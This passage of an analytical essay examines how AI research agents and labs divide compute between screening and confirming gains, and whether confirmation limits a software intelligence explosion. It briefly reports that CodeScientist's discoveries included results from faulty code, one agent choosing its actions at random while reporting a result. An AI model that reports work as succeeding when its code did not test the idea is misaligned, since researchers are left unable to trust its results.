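After a few rounds, the agent noticed that the same configuration scored about 0.005 bits per byte better on an H200 than on an H100, because the H200 completed more training steps in five minutes. Without being told to, the agent began testing ten or more ideas at a time on the H100s and rerunning the best two or three on the H200s. If the H200s had run only confirmations for all eight hours, the confirmation share would have been 3/16, or 19%. The real figure is probably lower, because the agent adopted this plan only partway through.

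A single extra run is weak protection against chance, but running it on the faster GPUs also tested whether a gain survived slightly longer training. Some gains didn't, such as those from ending training with a lower learning rate, which sometimes improved results on the H100s but consistently made them worse on the H200s.

Mixing two kinds of GPU also created a new source of false improvements. SkyPilot reports that a phase of fine-tuning improved the best score from 0.977 to 0.975 (lower is better), and that the 0.975 was measured on an H200. If the 0.977 was measured on an H100, the change of GPU could explain the whole gain.

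### Can two seeds confirm a gain of 0.00042?

*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of nine AI agents that worked on the same five-minute training task with an explicit rule for noise. If a candidate beats the current best recipe by more than twice the noise floor, the team accepts it. If it wins by less, an agent runs it again with a second seed, and the team accepts it only if it wins both times.

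The agents estimate the noise floor from these pairs of runs, so they don't need separate runs to measure it. With $n$ pairs of scores $a_i$ and $b_i$, the estimate is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

In one run of 75 experiments, the noise floor was 0.0010 bits per byte, based on seven pairs. If those pairs included the only second-seed runs, the confirmation share was about 9%.

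The team accepted seven improvements. The last column of the table uses the formula for 90% power that Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied to their own project, with each measured gain assumed to be the true one.

| Change | Measured gain | Gain in noise floors | Seeds needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the batch size | 0.00903 | 9.0 | 1 |
| Widen the model | 0.00359 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Remove one layer | 0.00188 | 1.9 | 6 |
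| Use fewer optimizer iterations | 0.00108 | 1.1 | 18 |
| Remove a safety margin in the optimizer | 0.00056 | 0.6 | 67 |
| Halve the short attention window | 0.00052 | 0.5 | 78 |
| Halve the window again | 0.00042 | 0.4 | 119 |

Two seeds are too few to distinguish the smallest gain from noise, which would take about 120 seeds on each side of the comparison. Gao and colleagues also give a lower noise estimate, 0.0007, but even at that level about 60 per side would be needed.

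Passing the two-seed rule is weak evidence for a gain this small. If the current best recipe's score is exactly right, a useless change passes 26% of the time:

$$\underbrace{0.023}_{\text{wins by more than } 2\sigma} + \underbrace{0.477\times 0.5}_{\text{wins narrowly, then wins again}} \approx 0.26.$$

A real gain of 0.00042 passes 46% of the time. If one in ten changes had a real gain of that size, about one in six of those that passed would be real improvements. In practice, the team accepted only about 9% of its candidates. Many of the rejected changes clearly made results worse, and the current best recipe may have scored well partly by luck, which would make it harder to beat.

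There is some other evidence for the smallest gain, which came from shortening the attention window. The change let the model complete 2.2% more training steps in five minutes. In SkyPilot's campaign, runs on H200s completed about 9% more steps and scored 0.005 better, so a small gain from 2.2% more steps is plausible. But a shorter window also limits how much text the model can use, and when the agents halved the window again, the two seeds gave conflicting results.

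Mistakes about the small changes would have mattered little here, because the three largest changes account for 85% of the total improvement. The team could also have tested the four smallest changes together. The measured gains from those four add up to 0.0026, and confirming a gain of that size takes only about four seeds with the changes and about four without.

The last 210 or so experiments in SkyPilot's campaign were a poorer use of compute. They brought gains of less than 0.0001 each, and with a noise floor of 0.001, confirming a gain of 0.0001 would take about 2,100 seeds for each of the two configurations being compared. The same 210 runs could have properly tested five earlier changes with gains of about 0.001, such as the optimizer setting that was the agent's largest late improvement.

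Gao and colleagues also repeated the whole search, which tests the research system and not just one recipe. Three searches of 62 to 75 experiments ended at 0.9777, 0.9780 and 0.9795. In the main comparison, which gave each system 50 experiments, AutoScientists reached 0.9777 and ordinary autoresearch reached 0.9790. The 0.0013 difference is smaller than the 0.0018 gap between the best and worst repeated searches, and autoresearch ran only once. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the team of agents is better at this task, even though most of its improvement on the starting recipe was real.

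### Six of nineteen discoveries

*CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes research ideas, writes the code to test them and reports the results. A researcher picked 50 of about 2,000 ideas, most of them about AI agents in text-based games and other virtual environments. The system attempted each selected idea five separate times, at an average cost of $4.23 per attempt, or about $1,060 in total.

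| Stage | Ideas remaining |
|---|---|
| Tested | 50 |
| Reported as discoveries | 19 |
| Passed review of the written paper by outside researchers | 13 |
| Also passed a check of the code and a replication with more samples | 6 |

The 32% that survived is slightly above the 16 to 29% that evaluators have found among other improvements claimed by AI agents. Three results disappeared when a researcher reran them with more samples. Each was a new agent design that had seemed to beat a standard one, and all three outside reviewers had rated each of them sound and novel. Reading the papers had not revealed that the results were due to chance. Most of the other rejected discoveries had weak baselines or faulty code. In one case, the agent built a map of its surroundings but never used it and chose its actions at random.

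The system attempted each idea five times and counted it as a discovery if any one attempt gave an interesting result. The four extra attempts therefore gave each idea more chances to look like a discovery, and counting them as confirmation, for a share of 80%, would be wrong. A useless idea with a 5% chance of looking good in one completed attempt has a 23% chance of looking good in at least one of five. The extra attempts would have confirmed something only if the system had required most of the five to agree.

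The real confirmation came afterwards, mainly from people reading code and logs, so its share of compute would understate the work involved. People also helped by choosing the ideas. In a pilot with no human input, only 2 of 100 ideas led to discoveries that passed the internal check. Jansen and colleagues note that the system's results vary too much for such small trials to show how much human help matters.

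### Why the shares differ so much

The table shows the two quantities that determine the confirmation share for four of the campaigns. In the nanoGPT speedrun row, we assume one run for each of the agent's roughly 90 screening experiments and count only its 19 successful records.

| Campaign | Candidates promoted | Compute to confirm one, relative to screening one | Confirmation share |
|---|---|---|---|
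| Twelve recipes in stages | 33% | 52 | 95% |
| Agent in the nanoGPT speedrun | 21% | 8 | 63% |
| Agent with 16 GPUs | about 20% | 1 | up to 19% |
| Team of nine agents | about 9% | 1 | about 9% |

The relative compute varies about fiftyfold but the promoted fraction less than fourfold, so most of the difference in relative compute comes from the length and number of confirmatory runs. Agents may also differ in how readily they retest, as the language models in Karim and Keon's simulated laboratory did.

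Spending a high share of compute on confirmation doesn't necessarily give strong protection against chance. The twelve-recipe project spent 95% of its compute on confirmation but tested each finalist with only two seeds on each machine at 12 hours. Two seeds were enough because the winner led the runner-up by at least 0.015 in every comparison, while seeds of the same recipe on the same machine differed by less than 0.001. The speedrun agent spent a lower share on confirmation but used eight seeds per record, so it could detect much smaller gains.

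More seeds, longer runs and larger models also protect against different errors, so one can't replace another, as experiments with batch size show. Halving the batch size gave the team of nine agents its largest gain and also helped in SkyPilot's campaign. Chavarro Polania found that doubling it from about 262,000 tokens to 524,000 raised the loss by 0.185 in two-minute runs, 0.082 in five-minute runs and 0.035 in ten-minute runs. A larger batch leaves time for fewer training steps, which matters most when training is very short.

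Doubling the batch from half a million tokens to a million helped set a record on the GPT-2 leaderboard, where a run then took nearly three hours on eight GPUs. According to the leaderboard's documentation, in a copy hosted by Mintlify, the smaller batch had suited a 12-layer model, but larger models work better with larger batches. More five-minute runs would not have revealed this. To guard against the problem, the leaderboard's rules require that a change work across models of different depths.

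### What AI companies publish

Large AI companies use far more compute than any of these projects, but they publish much less about how they divide it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' research and development compute went to final training runs, the runs that produced released models. Their figures for OpenAI are from 2024. Those for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai each cover a year between mid-2024 and late 2025 and are based on documents from the companies' stock-market listings.

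| Company | R&D compute spending | Final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 87.7% |

"Everything else" includes experiments of all sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. It also includes experimental runs that prepare for a final training run, which Epoch AI, the research organisation that published these estimates, calls derisking runs. These are probably the closest equivalent of confirmatory runs, but the estimates don't separate them from early screening. The estimates therefore don't show how much of a company's research compute goes to confirmation, only that experiments could take most of it.

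Confirmation's share of compute could be very high if companies work as Karpathy expects. He predicted that all leading labs would use groups of agents to tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". Suppose a company tests ideas at four scales, each taking ten times as much compute per idea as the one before. If it promotes one idea in ten each time, every scale takes the same total compute, and the last three account for 75%. If it promotes one in three, the last three account for 98%. These figures are illustrative, since no company has published its promotion rates.

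The spending estimates are also uncertain. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, whose final training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Denain and Wu point out that GPUs tend to be idle more during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. The balance between experiments and final runs may also have changed since 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, though that includes compute for serving customers.

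To calculate a company's confirmation share, outsiders would need to know how many experiments it runs at each scale, how many of those repeat an earlier test, and how many ideas it promotes. To interpret that share, they would also need to know how often promoted ideas fail, because a high share could mean either careful testing or a poor screen. Smaller groups have shown that releasing such data is possible. Prime Intellect, for example, published about 10,000 run logs from its agents' work on the nanoGPT speedrun, along with the agents' notes, scripts and settings.

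## Whether confirmation limits the value of more parallel researchers

An AI company can add researchers by starting more copies of a model, which takes far less time than installing more GPUs. If the extra researchers only propose more ideas, the company can soon have more candidates than it can test with a fixed budget of experiments.

### The limit on useful candidates

The average candidate costs $c_1 + p\,c_2$ to screen and, if it passes, to confirm. A budget $B$ can therefore test at most

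$$N_{\max} = \frac{B}{c_1 + p\,c_2}$$

candidates, however many researchers propose them. In the 10,000-run example with a 10% screening threshold, the limit is about 3,500. With no confirmation it would be 10,000.

The benefit of extra researchers starts to shrink well before that limit, because a group with fewer ideas can test each one more carefully. Suppose each AI agent proposes 50 candidates before the budget runs out, and the group uses roughly the best two-stage design for its number of candidates.

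| Agents | Candidates proposed | Real improvements among them | Real improvements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 50 | 44 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 100 | 55 |
| 53 | 2,650 | 133 | 57 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 500 | 57 |

Going from 10 agents to 20 adds 19 real improvements, and going from 20 to 40 adds 11. Adding agents beyond 53 gains nothing, and a group of 200 leaves almost three quarters of the proposals untested.

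The table overstates the yield of large teams in two ways. It treats all the proposals as different, whereas Anthropic's parallel agents tended to cluster on a few directions. It also leaves out the compute needed to run the agents. If running each agent takes as much compute as ten experiments, 200 agents use a fifth of the budget, and the yield falls from 57 to about 46.

### Better ideas and cheaper tests

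Beyond the limit, more researchers help only if they improve the ideas or the tests. The next table shows the 10,000-run example with one assumption changed at a time. Each case uses one screening run per candidate and a threshold close to the best for that case.

| Change | Real improvements found |
|---|---|
| None | 56 |
| Screening runs take half the compute | 72 |
| Confirmatory runs take half the compute | 85 |
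| Both take half the compute | 112 |
| Base rate rises from 5% to 10% | 104 |

Doubling the base rate slightly less than doubles the yield, because more candidates pass the screen and need confirmation. Halving the compute needed for confirmatory runs helps more than halving it for screening runs, because confirmation uses most of the compute in this example.

A larger team can also raise the base rate without having better ideas on average, provided it can pick out promising ones before running any experiments. Suppose the agents propose 33,000 candidates and a language model selects a tenth of them. If it selects 20% of the real improvements and 9.5% of the useless candidates, 10% of the selected candidates would be real improvements, and the group would find nearly twice as many. So the limit applies to candidates that reach an experiment, and a group with even a mediocre way of judging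 ideas beforehand can use many more proposals than it can test.

### The best of many ideas

Some groups want only the best idea. If ideas are equally promising beforehand and their true values follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. The best of 10,000 is 3.9 better, and the best of a million is 4.9 better. Going from 100 ideas to 10,000 therefore increases the winner's advantage by only about half, even with perfect tests. With noisy tests, the group often picks a worse candidate, and the gain is smaller in absolute terms.

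The slow growth depends on the assumption that effects are normally distributed. If large effects instead follow a power law with tail coefficient $\alpha$, the value of the best of $N$ ideas grows roughly as $N^{1/\alpha}$. A hundredfold increase in ideas then multiplies that value by 4.6 when $\alpha$ is 3, and by 55 when $\alpha$ is 1.15, which Azevedo and colleagues estimated for one measure at Bing. Nobody seems to have estimated the coefficient for changes to training recipes. In the run by the team of nine agents, one of the seven changes produced just over half of the total improvement, which may indicate a heavy tail, but this is only one search.

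### More winners and stricter tests

A group that tests more ideas also has more chances of a false win. To keep the chance of even one false win at 5% among $N$ candidates, it can divide the 5% by $N$, as geneticists do. With the same power as in the 10,000-run example, a gain of $\delta$ then needs

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{0.05/N} + 0.91)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

confirmatory runs for each promoted candidate. When the gain equals the noise floor, that is 18 runs for 100 candidates and 28 for 10,000. A hundred times as many ideas therefore takes only about 1.6 times as many repeats per winner.

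The number of apparent winners grows much faster than the number of runs needed to confirm each one. At a 10% screening threshold, 100 candidates produce about 11 apparent winners, which take about 200 runs to confirm. With 10,000 candidates, there are about 1,145 apparent winners, which take about 32,000 runs. The total rises 160-fold because there are about 100 times as many winners to check and each takes about 1.6 times as many runs under a stricter test. If a group only wants to keep the false-discovery share constant, it can leave the final test unchanged, and the number of runs per winner doesn't rise.

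### Waiting for long runs

Confirmation takes time as well as compute. Repeat runs with different seeds can happen at once, so they add little delay if the group has enough machines, but a longer training run does add delay. In the staged test of twelve recipes, one pass through the stages took at least 13 hours. A group that waits for the final result before choosing its next ideas can therefore finish at most 12 such passes in a week, however many agents it has.

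Faster researchers don't change this much either. If a cycle has two days of thinking and coding followed by a five-day run, researchers who did their part instantly would shorten the cycle from seven days to five, a 1.4x speed-up.

A group can avoid the wait by building on apparent wins before confirming them. But in the 10,000-run example, only 17% of the candidates that pass a 10% screen are real, so about five in six of those early follow-ups would start from a false win. A group also can't use the results of one run to design another that runs at the same time, which may partly explain why SkyPilot's 16 GPUs brought only a ninefold speed-up.

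### The argument that compute is a bottleneck

These calculations are part of a wider dispute about whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress enormously without more hardware. In this process, called a software intelligence explosion, AI systems develop better algorithms, which produce more capable AI systems that improve the algorithms even faster. Sceptics object that there wouldn't be enough compute for the experiments.

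Economists usually express the objection with a constant-elasticity production function. If $K$ is research compute, $L$ is research labour and both start at 1, the pace of progress is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\theta} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\theta}\right)^{1/\theta}.$$

The number $\theta$ measures how well one input can replace the other. It equals $1 - 1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of substitution. When $\theta$ is negative, the pace of progress cannot exceed $2^{-1/\theta}$ times its present level, even with unlimited labour.

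| $\theta$ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 50 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 4.9 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 5.9 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 7.1 | no ceiling |

An estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity at about 0.7, which implies a ceiling of roughly six. The ceiling on adding agents to the group of 20 in the earlier table is much lower, at 1.3 times as many improvements. But that ceiling applies only to researchers who add proposals of the same quality, while $L$ is meant to include every way research labour can help.

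Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from 2014–2024 data on four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed as the price of compute fell relative to wages. With raw compute as the input, the elasticity was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so researchers and compute would be good substitutes, and the gains from adding researchers would have no ceiling.

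They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs of the time. These experiments have become more expensive as models have grown, yet companies have spent more on compute, as one would expect if researchers could not replace the experiments. The elasticity in this version was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is within one standard error of zero, and a value of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

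Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second version but don't rely on it heavily. They had only one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, from OpenAI in a single year, and applied it to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments per company never changed, which is a serious problem when estimating how companies adjust that number. So the two elasticities mostly show how much the result depends on what counts as an experiment.

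Only the version with near-frontier experiments has much to do with confirmation. Small experiments can be enough for screening, but they are limited in how well they predict results at larger scale, so a company wants to see a change work at something like full size before putting it into an expensive training run. Companies have not disclosed how close to full size they go, but one guess is that they usually test new algorithms with at least a hundredth of the final compute.

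Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of an idea whose value depends on scale. In the example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ operations and four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. Noise in a low-compute screening run could easily hide an advantage of 1.1 times.

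### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Tom Davidson had earlier listed many replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), several of which concern compute in general. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and a software intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates of substitution tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms find new ways to use whatever input is plentiful. The estimates are also based on the number of workers and don't account for smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

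Two of the replies directly concern confirmation. One is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If a company can train a model of a given ability with half the compute, it can run twice as many screening and confirmation experiments on models of that ability. In the 10,000-run example, this is the row where both kinds of run take half the compute and the yield doubles.

However, as the easy improvements run out, the remaining ones are smaller and take more runs to confirm. If the typical gain shrinks by 30%, confirming it takes twice as many runs, which cancels a doubling of efficiency. Efficiency gains keep confirmation from becoming a bottleneck only if compute per run falls faster than the number of runs needed rises. Davidson's note doesn't compare the two rates, and the sizes of real improvements at leading companies are not public.

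The other reply is about near-frontier experiments. Davidson points out that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer of them. If those experiments had been essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the limit, but it is weaker for a single company. A company that goes from spending \$1 million on a model to \$100 million can still devote half of that to 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the final run. The number of experiments inside the leading companies may therefore have held steady while the world's total fell.

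Davidson thinks that $\theta$ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Within that range, the exact value matters little at first. The table above shows that with 50 times the labour, the pace is between 4.9 and 7.1 times the present one. The differences become large only with far more labour. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%, defining it as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year and without more hardware.

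### A slower, smaller company

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, approaches the question with a thought experiment about three companies that have the same total compute.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading company | Like a fast-growing leading company | Like the world's best 100 |
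| GPUs | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute in GPU-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The automated company's AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that the normal company would match the slow company's whole output in at most a tenth of a year. He argues that if losing that much research labour is so damaging, gaining a similar amount should help about as much. This suggests a speed-up of at least 10 times for the automated company, and his best guess is 20 times.

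The argument works only if the gains from adding labour mirror the losses from removing it, and they don't for researchers who only add proposals. In the first table of this section, cutting the team from 53 agents to 10 loses more than half of the real improvements, while increasing it from 53 to 200 adds none. Greenblatt answers this kind of objection by saying that it would be a strange coincidence if returns ran out at exactly the number and quality of researchers that companies have today. But it needn't be a coincidence, because a company chooses how much to spend on staff and how much on compute, and one that chose sensibly would end up near the point where returns run out.

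He also replies that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by a factor of at least ten million since 2012, far faster than the research workforce, and that neither input has become useless. Someone who counts only near-frontier experiments would answer that their number has not grown nearly as fast.

Most of Greenblatt's speed-up probably comes from researchers who are better and faster, so the thought experiment provides little evidence about the value of having more of them. With the harshest penalty he considers for working in parallel, 50 times as many researchers are worth only about five times as much ($50^{0.4}$). His argument is therefore about compute in general. It leaves open how the automated company would confirm its results, although very able researchers with 50 years to think would presumably waste fewer runs.

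### DeepScientist's 21 successes

*DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best data on what happens when a system has many more ideas than it can test. The AI system spent a month trying to improve on recent published methods for three tasks, using 16 GPUs at a time and more than 20,000 GPU-hours in total. A language model scored each new idea for usefulness, quality and value for exploration. The system tested the ideas with the best combined scores, then ran further experiments on those that beat the existing method.

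| Task | Ideas | Tested | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting text written by AI | 2,472 | 600 | 7 |
| Finding which agent made a team of agents fail | 1,077 | 196 | 12 |
| Making a language model run faster | 1,330 | 312 | 2 |

The system used about 18 GPU-hours per idea tested and about 950 per success. Testing all of the ideas would have taken more than 100,000 GPU-hours. At this budget, the system already had far more ideas than it could test, so more proposals of the same quality would not have been useful.

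Choosing among the ideas, on the other hand, seems to have helped a lot. When Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each task, practically none succeeded. At the success rates in the table, the 300 ideas would have produced about eight successes. Judging ideas on paper takes little compute, so it lets a group benefit from more proposals than it can test.

Fewer coding errors would also have helped. Experts examined 300 of the failed attempts and found that coding errors had stopped about 60% of them early. If that share holds for all the failures, only about 460 of the 1,108 attempts properly tested the idea. An agent that made no such errors would have completed up to 2.4 times as many proper tests in the same number of attempts, but it would have used more compute because the broken runs ended early.

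Weng and colleagues also ran the system for a week with different numbers of GPUs. It had no successes with 1 or 2 GPUs, 1 success with 4 GPUs, 4 with 8, and 11 with 16. They call the relationship near-linear, which fits the counts, but numbers this small would also fit many other relationships. Every GPU came with its own copy of the agent, so labour and compute rose together. The formula for $N_{\max}$ predicts proportional growth in that case, but so would a model in which only labour matters. The experiment shows that such a search can use more resources in parallel, but not which resource was scarce.

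Weng and colleagues conclude that validation and filtering have become the bottleneck. Their numbers support the claim about filtering but are less informative about confirmation, because the counts don't separate compute for first tests from compute for follow-up experiments.

### Ideas and search strategies

Other results suggest that good ideas are the scarcer input, at least for now. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether recent models could invent a training technique as good as a newly published human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, although the agents had used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. More confirmatory runs would have made it more certain that the agents' ideas were weak, without improving them.

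In *From Search to Research*, Deng, Cai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents develop signals for picking Chinese shares and scored the signals on later market data that the agents never saw. For the same number of iterations, several parallel searches did better than one long search. So splitting a fixed number of experiments among more researchers can improve results by exploring a wider range of ideas.

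The strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 5, also gained less as the search went on. Its score rose by 12 points between the third and sixth iterations and by 5 between the sixth and tenth. A cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored higher after ten iterations than Opus 5 did after three. However, these tasks use backtests on past prices, which take very little compute, unlike training experiments.

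### What the leading companies report

In October 2026, as Decrypt reported, Google DeepMind said that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one unusually strong model to more compute and organisational investment. One would expect this if experiments, rather than code, limited progress. But people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, so human attention could equally have been the limit. At the end of November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and neither is about confirmation.

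The evidence from Anthropic points more clearly to a speed-up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and 1.4 times when the comparison includes models from all developers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

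If these estimates are right, a shortage of experiments had not stopped AI from speeding up research at Anthropic by late 2026. The estimates don't show how far away a limit might be, since a doubling is compatible with a ceiling of six or of 32. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the reasoning closely.

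In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, but also that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan is describing research compute as a whole and doesn't divide it between new ideas and confirmation.

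The near-frontier argument is somewhat weaker because, according to Kaplan's article, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, less than outsiders had generally estimated. An experiment with a hundredth of that compute takes at most $10^{24}$ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100 GPUs running at 40% of peak speed could finish one in about seven hours, or about 1,250 a year. If confirming an idea took four such runs, two with the change and two without, the cluster could confirm about 300 ideas a year. That capacity is plenty for confirming large gains, but it would cover very few small ones, since each needs dozens of seeds.

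### What to measure

Several groups have proposed that companies publish how they use their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three measures, one of which is compute allocation. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want independent auditors to verify the figures, and estimate that capping the share of compute for capabilities work at 15% would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Their estimate assumes that research needs compute in general. Their sample disclosure puts all capabilities research in a single category, so a reader couldn't tell whether a company is short of confirmatory runs or good ideas.

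Davidson's more recent article proposes a measurement that would help with the question of scale. Companies can compare this year's algorithms with last year's twice, once at this year's larger training budget and once at last year's budget. In his invented figures, the new algorithms are about three times as efficient in the first comparison and 2.5 times in the second. If real figures were that close, most improvements would work without an increase in scale, and companies could confirm them with smaller runs. A large gap would favour the near-frontier view, but Davidson expects a small one.

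The most direct test would vary the number of researchers while keeping compute fixed, and then do the reverse. An experiment like DeepScientist's could run 16 agents and then 64 on 16 GPUs, and repeat both runs on 64 GPUs. The agents should be equally capable in every run, and the experimenters would have to count only improvements that hold up on fresh data at the scale that matters. Otherwise the larger team would seem to do better because it had more chances to be lucky.

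If testing is the limit, the count should rise with the number of GPUs but hardly at all with the number of agents. If it does rise with the number of agents at fixed compute, a second comparison could show why. In one version, the additional agents would only propose ideas, and in the other they would only choose ideas and design tests. Under the confirmation argument, the first version should bring little benefit, but the second could bring a large one.

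Such an experiment is feasible if the effect is large. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would take about 23 real improvements from the smaller team, or about two weeks at DeepScientist's best rate of 11 a week on 16 GPUs. Detecting a 30% increase, like the one from 20 agents to 53 in the first table, would take about 200 improvements from that team, or around 18 weeks at the same rate.
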